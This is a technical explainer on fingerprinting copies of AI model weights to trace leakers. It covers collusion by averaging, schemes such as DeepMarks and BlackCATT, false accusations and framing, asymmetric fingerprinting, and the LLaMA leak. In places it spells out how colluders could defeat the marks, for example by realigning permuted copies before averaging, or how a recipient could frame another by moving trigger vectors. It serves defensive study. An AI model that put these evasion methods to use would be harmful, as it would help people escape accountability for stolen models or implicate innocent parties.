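The developer can prevent this by drawing the size of each change from a bell curve. Five copies then have five different values at each weight, and the colluders can't tell from the differences how far the average is from the original. Their scores will average about *z*/*K* whether they take the average, the median, the midpoint of the extremes or a randomly chosen value.

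### What happens to bits

Averaging also weakens fingerprints in image generators. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* tests it on Stable Diffusion 2, with marks that the developer reads from the generated pictures. For three earlier marking schemes, a model averaged from two copies made pictures about as good as the unmarked model's. The averaged models scored between 23.7 and 24.2, and the unmarked model 23.3, on a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better. But only about 75% of the bits recovered from the averaged models' pictures matched either colluder's codeword.

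A majority vote on each bit would produce this result. Two random codewords agree on half of their bits, and if the other half are decided at random, each colluder matches on 75%. The same calculation comes close to the measured results for larger groups.

| Colluders | Match predicted by majority vote | Match measured in the three schemes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% to 77% |
| 3 | 75% | 72% to 76% |
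| 5 | 69% | 67% to 69% |
| 10 | 62% | 61% to 64% |
| 20 | 59% | 56% to 58% |

The codewords in these tests had 48 random bits, so an innocent recipient would typically match on 43% to 57% of them. Members of a group of 20 colluders are therefore hard to distinguish from innocent recipients. Much longer codewords could separate them, because colluders match at a slightly but consistently higher rate.

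### DeepMarks and block designs

DeepMarks, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, was designed to withstand averaging. In its simplest version, the developer shifts the weights of each recipient's copy in a direction independent of all the others. In a test with 30 recipients, the developer could identify three colluders, but with seven, the developer could not identify all of them at any threshold without also accusing an innocent recipient.

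The main version uses a code based on combinatorial block designs. A (31, 6, 1) design groups 31 positions into blocks of six so that any two positions appear together in exactly one block. There are 465 pairs of positions and each block contains 15 pairs, so the design has 465/15 = 31 blocks, one for each recipient. Any two blocks share exactly one position. A recipient's codeword has a 0 at the six positions in their block and a 1 at the other 25.

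The developer trains each copy so that a secret measurement of the weights is near +1 for every 1 in the codeword and near −1 for every 0. Suppose five recipients average their copies. Where all five have a 1, the measurement stays near +1. Where one of them has a 0, it drops to about (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Chen and colleagues count a position as 1 only if the measurement exceeds 0.85, so the averaged copy has a 1 only where all five recipients have one.

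The developer then looks for recipients whose six 0s all appear in the leaked copy. Every colluder fits this description, but no innocent recipient does if there are at most five colluders. An innocent recipient's block shares only one position with each colluder's block, so five colluders can account for at most five of that recipient's six 0s. The leaked copy has a 1 in the remaining position, which shows that the recipient was not involved. Six colluders could account for all six 0s, so the method is guaranteed to clear innocent recipients only when there are five or fewer colluders.

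Averaging unequally does not help a group of five, because the recipient who contributes most supplies at least a fifth of the result. That is enough to keep all six of that recipient's 0s below the threshold.

Chen and colleagues tried 10,000 random groups of each size on two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. They identified every colluder in groups of up to five and accused nobody else. With larger groups, false accusations appeared and the detection rate fell, levelling off at 19.35%, or 6/31, which is the share of colluders the developer would catch by naming six of the 31 recipients at random.

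In 2019, Chen and colleagues compared DeepMarks with the earlier marks of Uchida and colleagues. Three recipients averaged their copies of the marked layer of a photograph classifier, which remained 92.14% accurate, compared with 91.85% for the unmarked model. Chen and colleagues identified all the colluders with DeepMarks, but only 3.84% of them with the older marks. The comparison favors DeepMarks, because the older method was never meant to identify colluders and Chen and colleagues had to add a way of guessing them. They also found that DeepMarks became much worse at identifying small groups when colluders wrote new marks into the same layer before averaging it.

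A codeword of 31 positions is much shorter than the roughly 8,200 positions of a Tardos code for five colluders, although the Tardos code serves 1,000 recipients. By the same formula, a design with blocks of six would need only 181 positions for 1,000 recipients. The codewords can be this short because the design assumes that colluders average their copies and that the developer reads every position correctly. With five colluders, only one position may clear an innocent recipient, so misreading it could lead to a false accusation. DeepMarks is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much shorter codewords can be when the developer knows how colluders will combine their copies.

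### Copies that stop working when averaged

*DeepDIST* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) is designed to make averaged models useless rather than to trace them. Each recipient gets a copy that behaves the same but has differently transformed weights, so averaging combines weights that do not correspond. In the paper's tests, averaged models were 10% accurate on a task with ten categories and 1% on one with 100, no better than guessing.

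The two-neuron network from earlier shows why. Its neurons have incoming weights of (2, −1) and (1, 4), and outgoing weights of 3 and 5. In a reordered copy, the neurons swap places. Averaging the two copies gives two identical neurons with incoming weights of (1.5, 1.5) and outgoing weights of 4. For the inputs 1 and −1, both copies output 9, but the averaged network outputs 0.

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* applies the same idea to Stable Diffusion 2. The method adds a small module to the part of the model that produces the final image, then reorders, rescales and flips the signs of the module's weights differently for each recipient. Averaging two copies raised the distance between generated images and real photographs from about 24 to 80. Even a mixture of 90% of one copy and 10% of another produced badly damaged pictures. Choosing each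 weight at random from one of the two copies, or always taking the larger one, did not help the colluders either.

None of these attacks tried to realign the copies first, but colluders who know about the transformations would. They only need to match the neurons in one copy to those in another, which they can do without the original model or the developer's keys. They can scale each neuron's incoming weights to the same length, compare every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other, and pair the closest, ignoring signs. For one feed-forward layer of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, this takes about 121 million comparisons, which an AI chip can do in well under a second.

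The matching should be easy, as it was in Sweeney's tests, because the copies are the same model apart from the transformations and faint marks. In the published equations for the Stable Diffusion module, the filters of any two copies are also identical before the transformation. Once colluders have realigned the copies, they can average them as usual, which did not reduce picture quality in the version without transformations. Cheng and colleagues add a training term meant to make their transformations more secure, which may make matching harder. But the transformations are best treated as an obstacle for casual colluders, because they protect the model only until someone writes a matching program.

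If the developer has reordered only the hidden units within each feed-forward layer, colluders can also avoid averaging by swapping whole layers.

The approach fits badly with federated learning, because the server has to combine the participants' updates after every round. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues reject it because updates to differently arranged copies do not add up to a useful improvement. A server that had the keys could undo the reordering and sign flips before averaging, but with secure aggregation it receives only the sum of the updates and cannot separate them. Rescaling causes a further problem because it changes how the weights respond to training.

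### Triggers with Tardos answers

Averaging has a predictable effect on a pattern in the weights, but not on a model's answers to triggers. If the bank's copy answers a trigger with "frog" and the hosting company's copy answers "truck", the averaged model might answer "frog", "truck" or "ship". Answering "ship" would violate the marking assumption, because neither copy gives that answer.

In 2023, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González measured how often this happened with 100 copies of their Tardos-coded classifier for handwritten digits.

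| Treatment of the averaged copy | Two colluders | Six colluders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| 80% of weights pruned | 31.7% | 29.0% |

The percentages are the share of triggers for which the averaged model gave an answer that none of the colluders' copies gave. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González could compensate by using more triggers, and they found a colluder in every test, including 2,500 random groups of six. Tracing a lone leaker among 100 recipients took 18 queries on average, compared with about 600 when each recipient had separate triggers.

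The method worked only if all the copies started training from the same initial weights. It worked less well with triggers that looked like ordinary digits, because an averaged model tended to recognise the digit and give the correct answer.

In *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González studied groups of up to ten colluders among 100 participants in federated learning, again with handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the copies soon answered all the triggers correctly but could not be traced after averaging, apparently because the secret answers depended on a small set of fragile neurons. A high success rate on unaltered copies is therefore not evidence that fingerprints resist collusion.

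Dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, spread the secret answers more widely and made tracing possible. Giving more influence to the weights that matter most for the main task reduced the number of queries further. The paper still describes practical use as an open question. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues later found that dropout was not enough in larger networks.

### BlackCATT

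Their newer scheme, BlackCATT, prepares the copies for averaging during training. After each round of federated learning, the server trains every participant's copy to give its own secret answers. It also picks five other participants, averages the copy with each of theirs in turn, and checks how the averaged models answer. The quantity that training reduces for participant *j* is

*L*ⱼ = *E*(*j*'s answers, *j*'s copy) + 0.1 × Σ min(*E*(*j*'s answers, average), *E*(*m*'s answers, average))

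Here *E* measures the errors on the triggers, and the sum runs over the five other participants *m*. The minimum means that an averaged model may give either colluder's answer, but not a third one. If the bank's answer is "frog" and the hosting company's is "truck", training pushes the averaged model towards whichever of the two it is already closer to.

BlackCATT makes two other changes to ordinary trigger training. The server adjusts the trigger images slightly after each round, so that small differences between copies are enough to produce different answers. It can also train all the copies to respond alike to unrelated pictures, such as paintings. Without this step, copies of some networks become so different that the participants' updates are no longer compatible.

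Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested BlackCATT on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, using the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and the 100 of CIFAR-100. The standard set-up had 250 triggers and 20 participants, half of whom trained in each round. For each result, the researchers generally picked 100 random groups of participants and averaged the copies within each group.

At the end of training, BlackCATT always identified at least one colluder in groups of two. With five colluders, it failed to identify any of them in 54% of cases for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, but always identified at least one for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The number of categories may explain part of the difference, since participants are easier to tell apart with 100 possible answers than with ten.

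BlackCATT also remained mostly effective when colluders combined whole layers picked at random from their copies, although it had been trained only on averaged models. When the colluders pruned and fine-tuned the averaged model, detection remained likely for groups of up to three on CIFAR-10 and up to four on CIFAR-100.

#### Leaks from early rounds

Participants can also leak a model before its marks are reliable. The table shows how often the developer failed to identify any colluder, depending on when the model leaked. The first figure in each pair is for two colluders and the second for five.

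| Model and round of the leak | Accuracy | Missed with the final triggers | Missed with the triggers from that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, round 250 | 86.5% | 100% / 100% | 63% / 100% |
| VGG16, round 500 | 87.5% | 20% / 94% | 0% / 50% |
| VGG16, round 1,000 | 87.6% | 0% / 81% | 0% / 55% |
| VGG16, round 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% / 54% | 0% / 54% |
| ResNet18, round 250 | 68.9% | 72% / 100% | 8% / 82% |
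| ResNet18, round 500 | 69.4% | 0% / 39% | 0% / 13% |
| ResNet18, round 1,000 | 69.7% | 0% / 11% | 0% / 1% |
| ResNet18, round 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Two colluding recipients who waited until after round 250 to take VGG16 could probably avoid being traced, with a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy. The server can reduce this risk by keeping old versions of the triggers. A set of 250 small images takes up less than a megabyte, so 1,500 versions would need about a gigabyte. However, the developer would not know which round the leaked model came from, and trying several versions would take more queries and increase the chance of an accidental match.

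More computation also helps. With five trigger adjustments per round instead of one, the chance that two colluders would escape fell to 50% at about round 125 rather than round 255. But the model's highest accuracy dropped from 70.5% to 69.5%.

#### Measured false accusations

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues set the permitted false accusation rate at one in a million, and no false accusations occurred in their main experiments. A few thousand tests are too few to confirm such a low rate, so they raised the permitted rate to 10% and counted the false accusations.

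| Test | Innocent participant accused |
|---|---|
| 20 participants, up to five colluders | 0% to 1.0% |
| 40 participants, up to five colluders | 0% to 4.2% |
| 60 participants, up to five colluders | 0% to 1.0% |
| 250 unrelated, unmarked models, 60 participants | 8.4% |

All of these rates are below the limit, but the rate for unrelated models is close to it. The tests are also weak evidence about the one-in-a-million setting, because a formula can be accurate for common errors and wrong for very rare ones. The theory assumes that the trigger images are independent of the answers assigned to them, but BlackCATT adjusts the images to fit those answers, which weakens the assumption.

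Another way of assigning answers, which spreads them more evenly across the categories, had made tracing more efficient in 2023. But with BlackCATT, it sometimes led to false accusations against particular participants, especially after colluders had heavily pruned and retrained a VGG16 model, so Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues did not use it.

BlackCATT has other limits. All participants had similar data. The most effective triggers looked like random noise, which an operator could filter out, and more natural-looking triggers worked less well.

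### What is known about large language models

The evidence for DeepMarks, the Tardos-labelled triggers and BlackCATT comes only from small image classifiers such as ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights. A language model with seven billion weights is about 600 times larger. Language models also answer in sentences instead of choosing a category, so BlackCATT would need an extra component to turn their answers into symbols. Nasery and colleagues did study collusion with a language model, but possibly only in simulation.

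Most of the other evidence comes from merging different models that people have fine-tuned from the same base. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MergePrint*, designed an ownership mark to survive it. They train the model to give a secret answer even when most of its differences from the base model are removed:

practice model = base + 0.1 × (marked model − base)

If the secret answer works in the practice model, it should also work when the marked model makes up only a tenth of a merged model. Yamabe and colleagues tested this on two models derived from LLaMA-2-7B, one for mathematics and one for conversation. The secret answer survived at 10%, whereas two older methods had almost completely failed at 50%. Marking took less than ten minutes and barely changed the models' performance.

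In the test most relevant to collusion, Yamabe and colleagues put one mark in the mathematics model and another in the conversation model, then merged both with a third model. Most of the merged models gave both secret answers every time, and the lowest success rate was 93%. In a separate test, a single mark generally survived when up to seven models were merged with equal weights, but under one merging method it disappeared when the seventh model was added.

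These were different models rather than several recipients' copies of one model, but the arithmetic is similar. When ten recipients average their copies, each copy's mark keeps a tenth of its strength, as in the practice model. If each recipient had a separate trigger, the averaged model might respond to all ten and identify the whole group. But the marks could interfere with one another, and colluders who compare their copies might find something more effective than averaging.

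*EverTracer* (2025) also tests whether an ownership mark survives merging. It trains the model to memorise certain texts, then checks whether a suspect model assigns them unusually high probability, which requires access to the suspect model's token probabilities. Its merging tests are also limited in scope and concern ownership rather than tracing.

Patterns in the weights are easier to predict, because averaging divides them by *K* in a model of any size. How much people will change the model afterwards is uncertain. A developer can test the effect of such changes before delivering any copies by averaging some of its own marked copies, fine-tuning and quantising the result, and checking how many of the simulated colluders still score above the threshold.

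## How can an innocent recipient be blamed for a leak?

An innocent recipient's codeword can match a leaked model by chance. A correct match can also implicate an innocent recipient if somebody stole their copy or forged the evidence, or if the developer mixed up two deliveries. The false accusation rates discussed so far cover only chance matches.

### Searching thousands of models

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recipients and uses a test with a one-in-a-million chance of falsely accusing any given innocent recipient. For one leaked file, the expected number of false accusations is 0.001. But if the developer also scans 10,000 models on a public hosting site for stolen copies, that takes 10 million comparisons. The developer should then expect ten false accusations even if none of the models were stolen.

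To limit the risk for the whole search, the developer has to divide the allowed risk by the number of comparisons and use the result as the limit for each one. The table shows the thresholds for a 1% overall risk. It uses the detection score from the earlier examples, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for innocent recipients.

| Models tested | Comparisons | Expected false accusations at one in a million | Threshold for a 1% overall risk |
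|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 10 | 6.0 |

Raising the threshold makes little difference to the chance of catching a lone leaker who scores 20, as in the earlier example. But if five recipients average their copies and score about 4 each, raising it from 4.75 to 6 cuts the chance of naming at least one of them from about 72% to 11%.

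A match from a large search is also weaker evidence than the same match from a single leaked file. Suppose the test falsely matches 1 in 1,000 files. If the developer's model appears on a file-sharing site, somebody almost certainly leaked it. The developer can expect one true match and 0.001 false ones, so a match is about 99.9% likely to be right. If the developer scans 10,000 models and just one is stolen, it can expect one true match and about ten false ones, so any given match has about a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

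These figures apply when the test's only output is whether a score passed 4.75. A score of 20 would be convincing after any realistic number of searches, so an accusation should include the score and the number of comparisons made.

The developer can avoid most of the problem by first using a mark shared by all copies to check which models descend from its own. If only 20 of the 10,000 do, 20,000 comparisons remain, with 0.02 expected false accusations. Matches from related models should count as one piece of evidence, because if a public model happens to match the bank's codeword, hundreds of its fine-tuned versions may match too.

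*ZK-Trace* allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming an innocent participant in each investigation, and notes that repeated investigations need a limit on their combined risk. A hundred investigations at that rate would carry a nearly 10% risk of naming at least one innocent participant. The method recalculates the risk from the exact string recovered from each leaked copy. If a participant's score passes the threshold but the calculation does not confirm that the risk is within the limit, the result is only an "uncertified lead".

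In tests with ten participants, this procedure identified the source of all 160 single copies and at least one culprit in 712 of 720 averages of two copies, with no false accusations. In a separate comparison, a DeepMarks-type code, which assumes that the developer reads every position correctly, led to false accusations in half of the groups tested.

Repeated checks during one investigation also raise the risk of a false accusation. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues use a threshold that depends on the number of queries sent so far. A developer who checks the scores after every query, and accuses the first participant to cross the threshold, has many chances to get a false match. It is safer to fix the number of queries beforehand, or to allow for the extra checks when setting the threshold.

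### Whose copy it was and who leaked it

In December 2015, Quentin Tarantino's film *The Hateful Eight* appeared on file-sharing sites days before its release. The Hollywood Reporter's *Hateful Eight* article says a watermark led investigators to a DVD screener sent to Andrew Kosove, co-chief executive of the production company Alcon Entertainment. An office assistant had signed for the disc. "I've never seen this DVD," Kosove said. TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated 'Hateful Eight' Screener to Alcon Executive* adds that Kosove did not know it had arrived.

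FBI agents went to Alcon's offices to find out who had handled the disc. The Hollywood Reporter thought Kosove was probably a victim, since another employee could have uploaded the film or somebody could have stolen the disc. Hive-CM8, the group that posted the film, later said it had bought its copies from "a guy on the street", according to TorrentFreak's *Hive-CM8 Apologizes For Leaking Hateful Eight DVD Screener*. Nothing suggests that investigators misread the watermark, but they could not learn from it how the disc had got from Alcon's offices to the street. The press named Kosove while they were still trying to find out.

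Other leaks from the same source can help identify who was responsible. *Pirates Apologize For Leaking Quentin Tarantino's New Film* (Chew, 2015) reports that Hive-CM8 said it had about 40 films to release. If their watermarks had all led to Alcon, somebody with regular access to its post would have been a likely suspect. If they had led to many different offices, a courier or the company that made the discs would have been a more likely suspect. A developer with several leaked models could compare their fingerprints in the same way.

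Model weights can leave a recipient's control in at least as many ways as a DVD. In the earlier example, if the bank's copy leaks, any of these people could be responsible:

| Who might have taken the bank's copy | What could help to show it |
|---|---|
| An outside intruder | Traces of a break-in, unusual outgoing traffic |
| An employee | Records of who opened or copied the file |
| A contractor | The contractor's logins and the dates of its work |
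| Someone using a shared account | The device and time of the login, since the account name fits several people |
| Staff at a hosting provider | The provider's own logs, which the bank may not be able to see |

A thief can copy a 140-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit connection in about 19 minutes. If the thief first quantises it to four bits per weight, it shrinks to about 35 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick, so the theft may leave no trace in the network logs.

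The developer can narrow the search by giving the bank a separately marked copy for each office or hosting provider that needs one. A match would then lead to a smaller group of people, but not to an individual. However, anyone with access to several of these copies would have more material for collusion.

### When the sender has every copy

The bank's copy might also have leaked from the developer. In an ordinary scheme, the developer makes the marked copy and could upload it to frame the bank. Pfitzmann and Waidner conclude in *Anonymous Fingerprinting* that such a seller cannot convince anyone else of a buyer's guilt, because the seller could have fabricated everything in the leaked copy. A guilty recipient can therefore blame the developer.

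This can happen even if the developer is honest. One of its employees could leak the bank's copy, or an intruder could steal it from the developer's storage. Even if the developer keeps only the original model and a short key for each recipient, a thief who takes both can still produce any recipient's copy. *ZK-Trace* acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish a leak by the server from a leak by the participant who received the same copy.

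With a Tardos code, a dishonest developer can frame a recipient without changing the leaked file. Each recipient's score depends on biases that only the developer knows. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) shows that the developer can replace some of these biases after the leak until an innocent recipient's score is high enough to accuse them.

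Suppose three recipients make a mixed copy by taking each of its 1,000 symbols from one of their own copies, chosen at random. An innocent recipient's codeword matches the mixed copy at about 75% of positions, because many symbols are common. If the developer redraws the bias for a position at random, the innocent recipient gains an average of 2.16 points there for a match and loses an average of 2.16 for a mismatch. The average gain is 0.75 × 2.16 − 0.25 × 2.16, or about 1.08 points per changed position. The three colluders average about 212 points before any changes, so changing roughly 200 biases gives the innocent recipient a similar score.

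A judge would see nothing odd, because the new biases follow the same distribution as the old ones. As a remedy, Charpentier and colleagues propose recording the biases in encrypted form in a public directory that nobody can alter, before any sale takes place.

A developer can also fake a match with a model that somebody else trained independently. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* by searching for inputs that fool many models in the same way. Their false claims succeeded against every ownership scheme they tested, and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service. Timestamps did not prevent the attack, because the accuser could register the inputs before the other model existed. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a similar attack. A startup that receives a developer's weights and also trains its own models could face such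 a claim, so a judge should also test the accuser's inputs on unrelated models.

### Keeping the marked copy from the developer

Birgit Pfitzmann and Matthias Schunter proposed a solution in 1996, called asymmetric fingerprinting, in which only the recipient ever sees the marked copy. The version by Pfitzmann and Waidner works roughly as follows, leaving out the steps that keep buyers anonymous:

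1. The bank writes a digital signature on a text that describes the purchase. Only the bank can produce this signature.
2. It sends the developer a commitment, which is like a sealed envelope containing the signature, and proves that the signature inside is valid without revealing it.
3. The two parties run a joint computation. The developer supplies the model and the bank supplies the signature, but only the bank receives the result, a copy with the signature hidden in it.
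4. If that copy leaks, the developer extracts the signature and shows it to an arbiter.

The developer could not have forged the signature or seen it before the leak, so its possession of the signature is evidence that the bank's copy leaked. In some schemes, the accused has to take part in the trial to deny the charge. *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation* (Pfitzmann and Sadeghi, 2000) aims to give the seller enough evidence to convince an arbiter without the buyer's participation. But Pfitzmann and Waidner point out that a real court would have to hear the buyer anyway, for instance about whether somebody stole the copy. Asymmetric fingerprinting protects the bank against the developer and thieves at the developer's offices, but not against thieves at the bank.

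Buyer-seller watermarking achieves a similar result with encryption that allows calculations on encrypted numbers. *Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocol with Additive Homomorphism* (2008) credits Nasir Memon and Ping Wah Wong with the first known protocol of this kind, published in 2001. Charpentier and colleagues outline a later version that suits Tardos codes.

Suppose the developer can store a certain weight as 310 to represent a 0 or as 330 to represent a 1. The bank encrypts its secret bit *X* with its own key and sends the result, E(*X*). The developer cannot decrypt it but can calculate

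E(310) × E(*X*)²⁰ = E(310 + 20*X*)

This works because multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the numbers inside. The bank decrypts the result and gets 310 if its bit is 0 or 330 if it is 1. The developer does not learn which value the bank received, and the bank does not learn the other value.

The bank can't choose its own bits, because a Tardos code requires each bit to be 1 with a particular secret probability. Charpentier and colleagues solve this by having the bank pick each bit from an encrypted list. For a probability of 0.3, the developer prepares a list of 100 encrypted bits, 30 of them 1s and 70 of them 0s. The bank picks one without seeing the others, and the developer does not see which one it picked.

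This leaves the developer with no codewords to compare with a leaked copy. The bank therefore reveals half of its bits, without knowing which half. After a leak, the developer uses these bits to list suspects. A judge then obtains the original biases and the suspects' full codewords, and can base the decision on the bits the developer never knew. Each half must be long enough to identify a colluder by itself, so the code doubles in length, from 8,200 positions in the earlier example to about 16,400.

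### Encrypting a 140-gigabyte model

These protocols were designed for images, films and similar media, so applying them to a model with 70 billion weights would require some redesign. With a common type of encryption and 2,048-bit keys, each encrypted number takes 512 bytes, compared with two bytes for an ordinary weight. The estimates below assume that each encryption takes one processor core five milliseconds.

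| Method | Data sent to each recipient | Developer's encryption work |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt every weight separately | About 36 terabytes | About 97,000 core-hours |
| Pack 127 weights into each encrypted number | About 280 gigabytes | About 770 core-hours |
| Encrypt only a million marked weights | About 140.5 gigabytes | About 1.4 core-hours |
| Send two locked versions of every block | About 280 gigabytes | Minutes, after locking the blocks once |

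Weights can be packed into groups if all the weights in a group carry the same bit of the codeword. This is easy to arrange in a model with 70 billion weights, because each of the codeword's 16,400 bits could cover about 4.3 million of them. Encrypting only the marked weights takes little computation, but the recipient can then see which weights are marked. Adding noise to a million marked weights would probably do the model little harm and could destroy the mark.

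The last method combines the card trick with the A/B marking used in video streaming. The developer divides the model into 16,400 blocks, makes two slightly different versions of each, and encrypts each version with its own key. All recipients can download the same 280-gigabyte file. For each block, the recipient gets one of the two keys through the card trick, so the developer does not know which version the recipient can decrypt. This method looks the most practical, but a developer would first have to test whether the marks survive fine-tuning and collusion.

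All four methods rule out separate fine-tuning for each recipient, because training a large model on encrypted weights would be far too slow. They also prevent the developer from testing the finished copy. The developer could instead test a sample of copies with random codewords and ask the recipient to report any faults.

A simpler option is to have a trusted independent company mark and deliver the copies, as suggested earlier for federated learning. This may be enough for a few licensees with signed contracts.

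### Framing by another recipient

Another recipient can also frame the bank. Frameproof codes prevent a limited number of colluders from combining their codewords into someone else's, but they don't help if someone learns the bank's codeword another way, such as by stealing the register or bribing someone with access to it. *ZK-Trace*'s limit on false accusations assumes that whoever made the leaked copy knew nothing about an innocent participant's codeword beyond the biases.

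Triggers are easier to imitate than a secret pattern in the weights. If the bank uses its copy to run a public chatbot, a rival who discovers the bank's triggers can record the answers. The rival can then train its own copy to give the same answers and leak that copy.

In federated learning, EmbTracker makes it easy to frame an innocent participant because every participant's trigger word has the same marked vector. A participant who finds this vector could move it from their own trigger word to another word in the table. If that word belonged to another participant, the leaked model would implicate that participant. Copying the vector to thousands of words could implicate everyone.

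A developer can reduce these risks by checking any trigger match against a secret pattern in the weights. The two marks should have separate keys, stored in different places, so that a single theft does not expose both. A model that gives the bank's secret answers but contains the startup's pattern would suggest framing, or collusion between them.

### Mistakes in the register

A developer can read a fingerprint correctly and still blame the wrong recipient if its records don't match the copies it sent out. An employee might swap the files meant for a bank and a startup. If either copy then leaked, the developer would accuse the other company. Software could also give two recipients the same codeword, or an employee could replace a damaged download without recording the new copy.

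Delivery mistakes are probably much more common than one in a million. If one delivery in 1,000 goes to the wrong recipient, a perfect match will point to the wrong recipient in about one leak in 1,000, however long the codeword is.

Signed receipts would catch most of these errors. After downloading the model, the recipient calculates the file's checksum, signs it and returns it. The developer compares the checksum with the register before letting the recipient use the model. If the developer does not know the finished file, as in asymmetric fingerprinting, the signed checksum still records what the recipient received.

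### Before making an accusation

Before delivering any copies, the developer should commit to its register by publishing a timestamped checksum of the codewords, biases, reading method and threshold. It should mix random data into the register first so that nobody can guess the contents from the checksum. In *ZK-Trace*, a judge can check each participant's entry against such a commitment. The commitment prevents the developer from changing an entry after a leak, but the developer could still make another copy with the original codeword. The developer also needs separate evidence, such as a signed receipt, to show that the recipient received the copy.

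The stated error rate should cover the whole investigation, including the models that did not match and any reading methods that the developer tried and abandoned. An outsider can check the rate of chance matches by generating three million random codewords that were never assigned to a recipient and scoring them against the leaked string. If none passes the threshold, the true rate is below one in a million with about 95% confidence. For a code with 8,200 positions, this takes about 25 billion additions, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Three million is far more than the few thousand in the BlackCATT experiments, but the test fails if the developer tuned the marks to particular codewords, as BlackCATT does.

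An independent expert should repeat the fingerprint reading without knowing whom the developer suspects, and should write down the recovered string before seeing the register. Someone who already has a suspect in mind may keep adjusting the method until that suspect's score is high enough.

Investigators then need access logs from both the recipient and the developer, covering everyone who could open the marked copy or the keys used to make it. They can settle some cases immediately by checking dates. If the leaked file was online before the bank received its copy, the leak came from somewhere else.

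Finally, the accused recipient needs enough information to answer the accusation. Its own expert should be able to examine the leaked file, the fingerprint reading and the delivery receipt, under rules that keep other recipients' codewords secret. The bank might show that its copy has a different fingerprint from the registered one, or that an intruder had access to its servers. In *ZK-Trace*, participants can also prove that they hold the secret belonging to their registered identity, but this does not clear them, because a guilty participant can do the same.

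Pfitzmann and Waidner write that being wrongly found guilty is "a fate much worse than losing some revenue". The developer should therefore approach the recipient privately first. It should do so soon, because a recipient whose copy was stolen may not know about the theft, and its systems may automatically delete the logs that could clear it.

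## Could marked copies have traced the LLaMA and Miqu leaks?

Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu both leaked after their developers gave the weights to a limited group, which is the situation recipient fingerprints are designed for. But neither leak clearly shows whether fingerprints would have made a difference, because LLaMA's leaker made a careless mistake that may have let Meta identify them without fingerprints, and the Miqu file already carried a watermark of some kind.

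### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta's plan to grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people at government and civil society organisations, and industry laboratories. The license allowed only noncommercial use.

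Applicants filled in an online form. According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* repository, Meta then emailed each successful applicant a signed link to paste into a short download script. A signed link is a web address that contains a cryptographic signature. Anyone who has the full address can download the files until the link expires or the owner disables it.

The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that a torrent of the LLaMA models appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March. A torrent lets people download files from one another instead of from a central server. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's download instructions to "save bandwidth".

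Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, started downloading the torrent and noticed that one of its files contained a working link to Meta's server. The link was much faster than the torrent, so Presser published a script that used it. Meta disabled the link within about two hours, at 2:43 a.m. US Central time according to an early version of Presser's *llama-dl* page. By 3:58 a.m. Presser had put all 235 gigabytes on another server and updated the script.

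### Meta's response

On 6 March, Meta asked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to remove copies of LLaMA. Two weeks later it sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright complaint about Presser's page, which contained a script for downloading the weights but not the weights themselves. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) said that most copies of the page also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 repositories.

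On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and which "technical and administrative safeguards" it had used to keep the model from spreading. They also asked how Meta had tracked LLaMA's distribution, and whether it had considered letting researchers query the model or run it in a restricted environment instead.

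The senators gave Meta until 15 June to answer their questions. Full answers would probably have shown whether the LLaMA copies were marked, but Meta does not appear to have published a reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat.

On 18 July, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, much more widely. Most companies could use it commercially, though Fortune (2023) noted that those with at least 700 million monthly users had to request a license.

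### Could Meta already identify the leaker?

Presser used the link in the torrent to download the models from Meta's server, which showed that the link was genuine. Presser believes the leaker accidentally left their own link in the download script. In the interview, Presser guessed that Meta had created a separate link for each approved person and could look up the leaked one in its records: "I'd be shocked if they don't simply go through that list".

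This is a plausible inference from someone outside the company. A signed link does not have to contain the recipient's name, so Meta would have needed a record of who received which link. Copies of the emails it used to send the links could have served as that record. Its server logs may also have shown where the leaker's link was used before the torrent appeared, when probably only the leaker was using it.

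Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives a different account. It reports that the leaker left a "unique identifier code in the leaked model", and that Meta had put the code there to catch leakers. If so, Meta was already using recipient fingerprints in 2023, but the article gives no source for the claim and does not describe the code.

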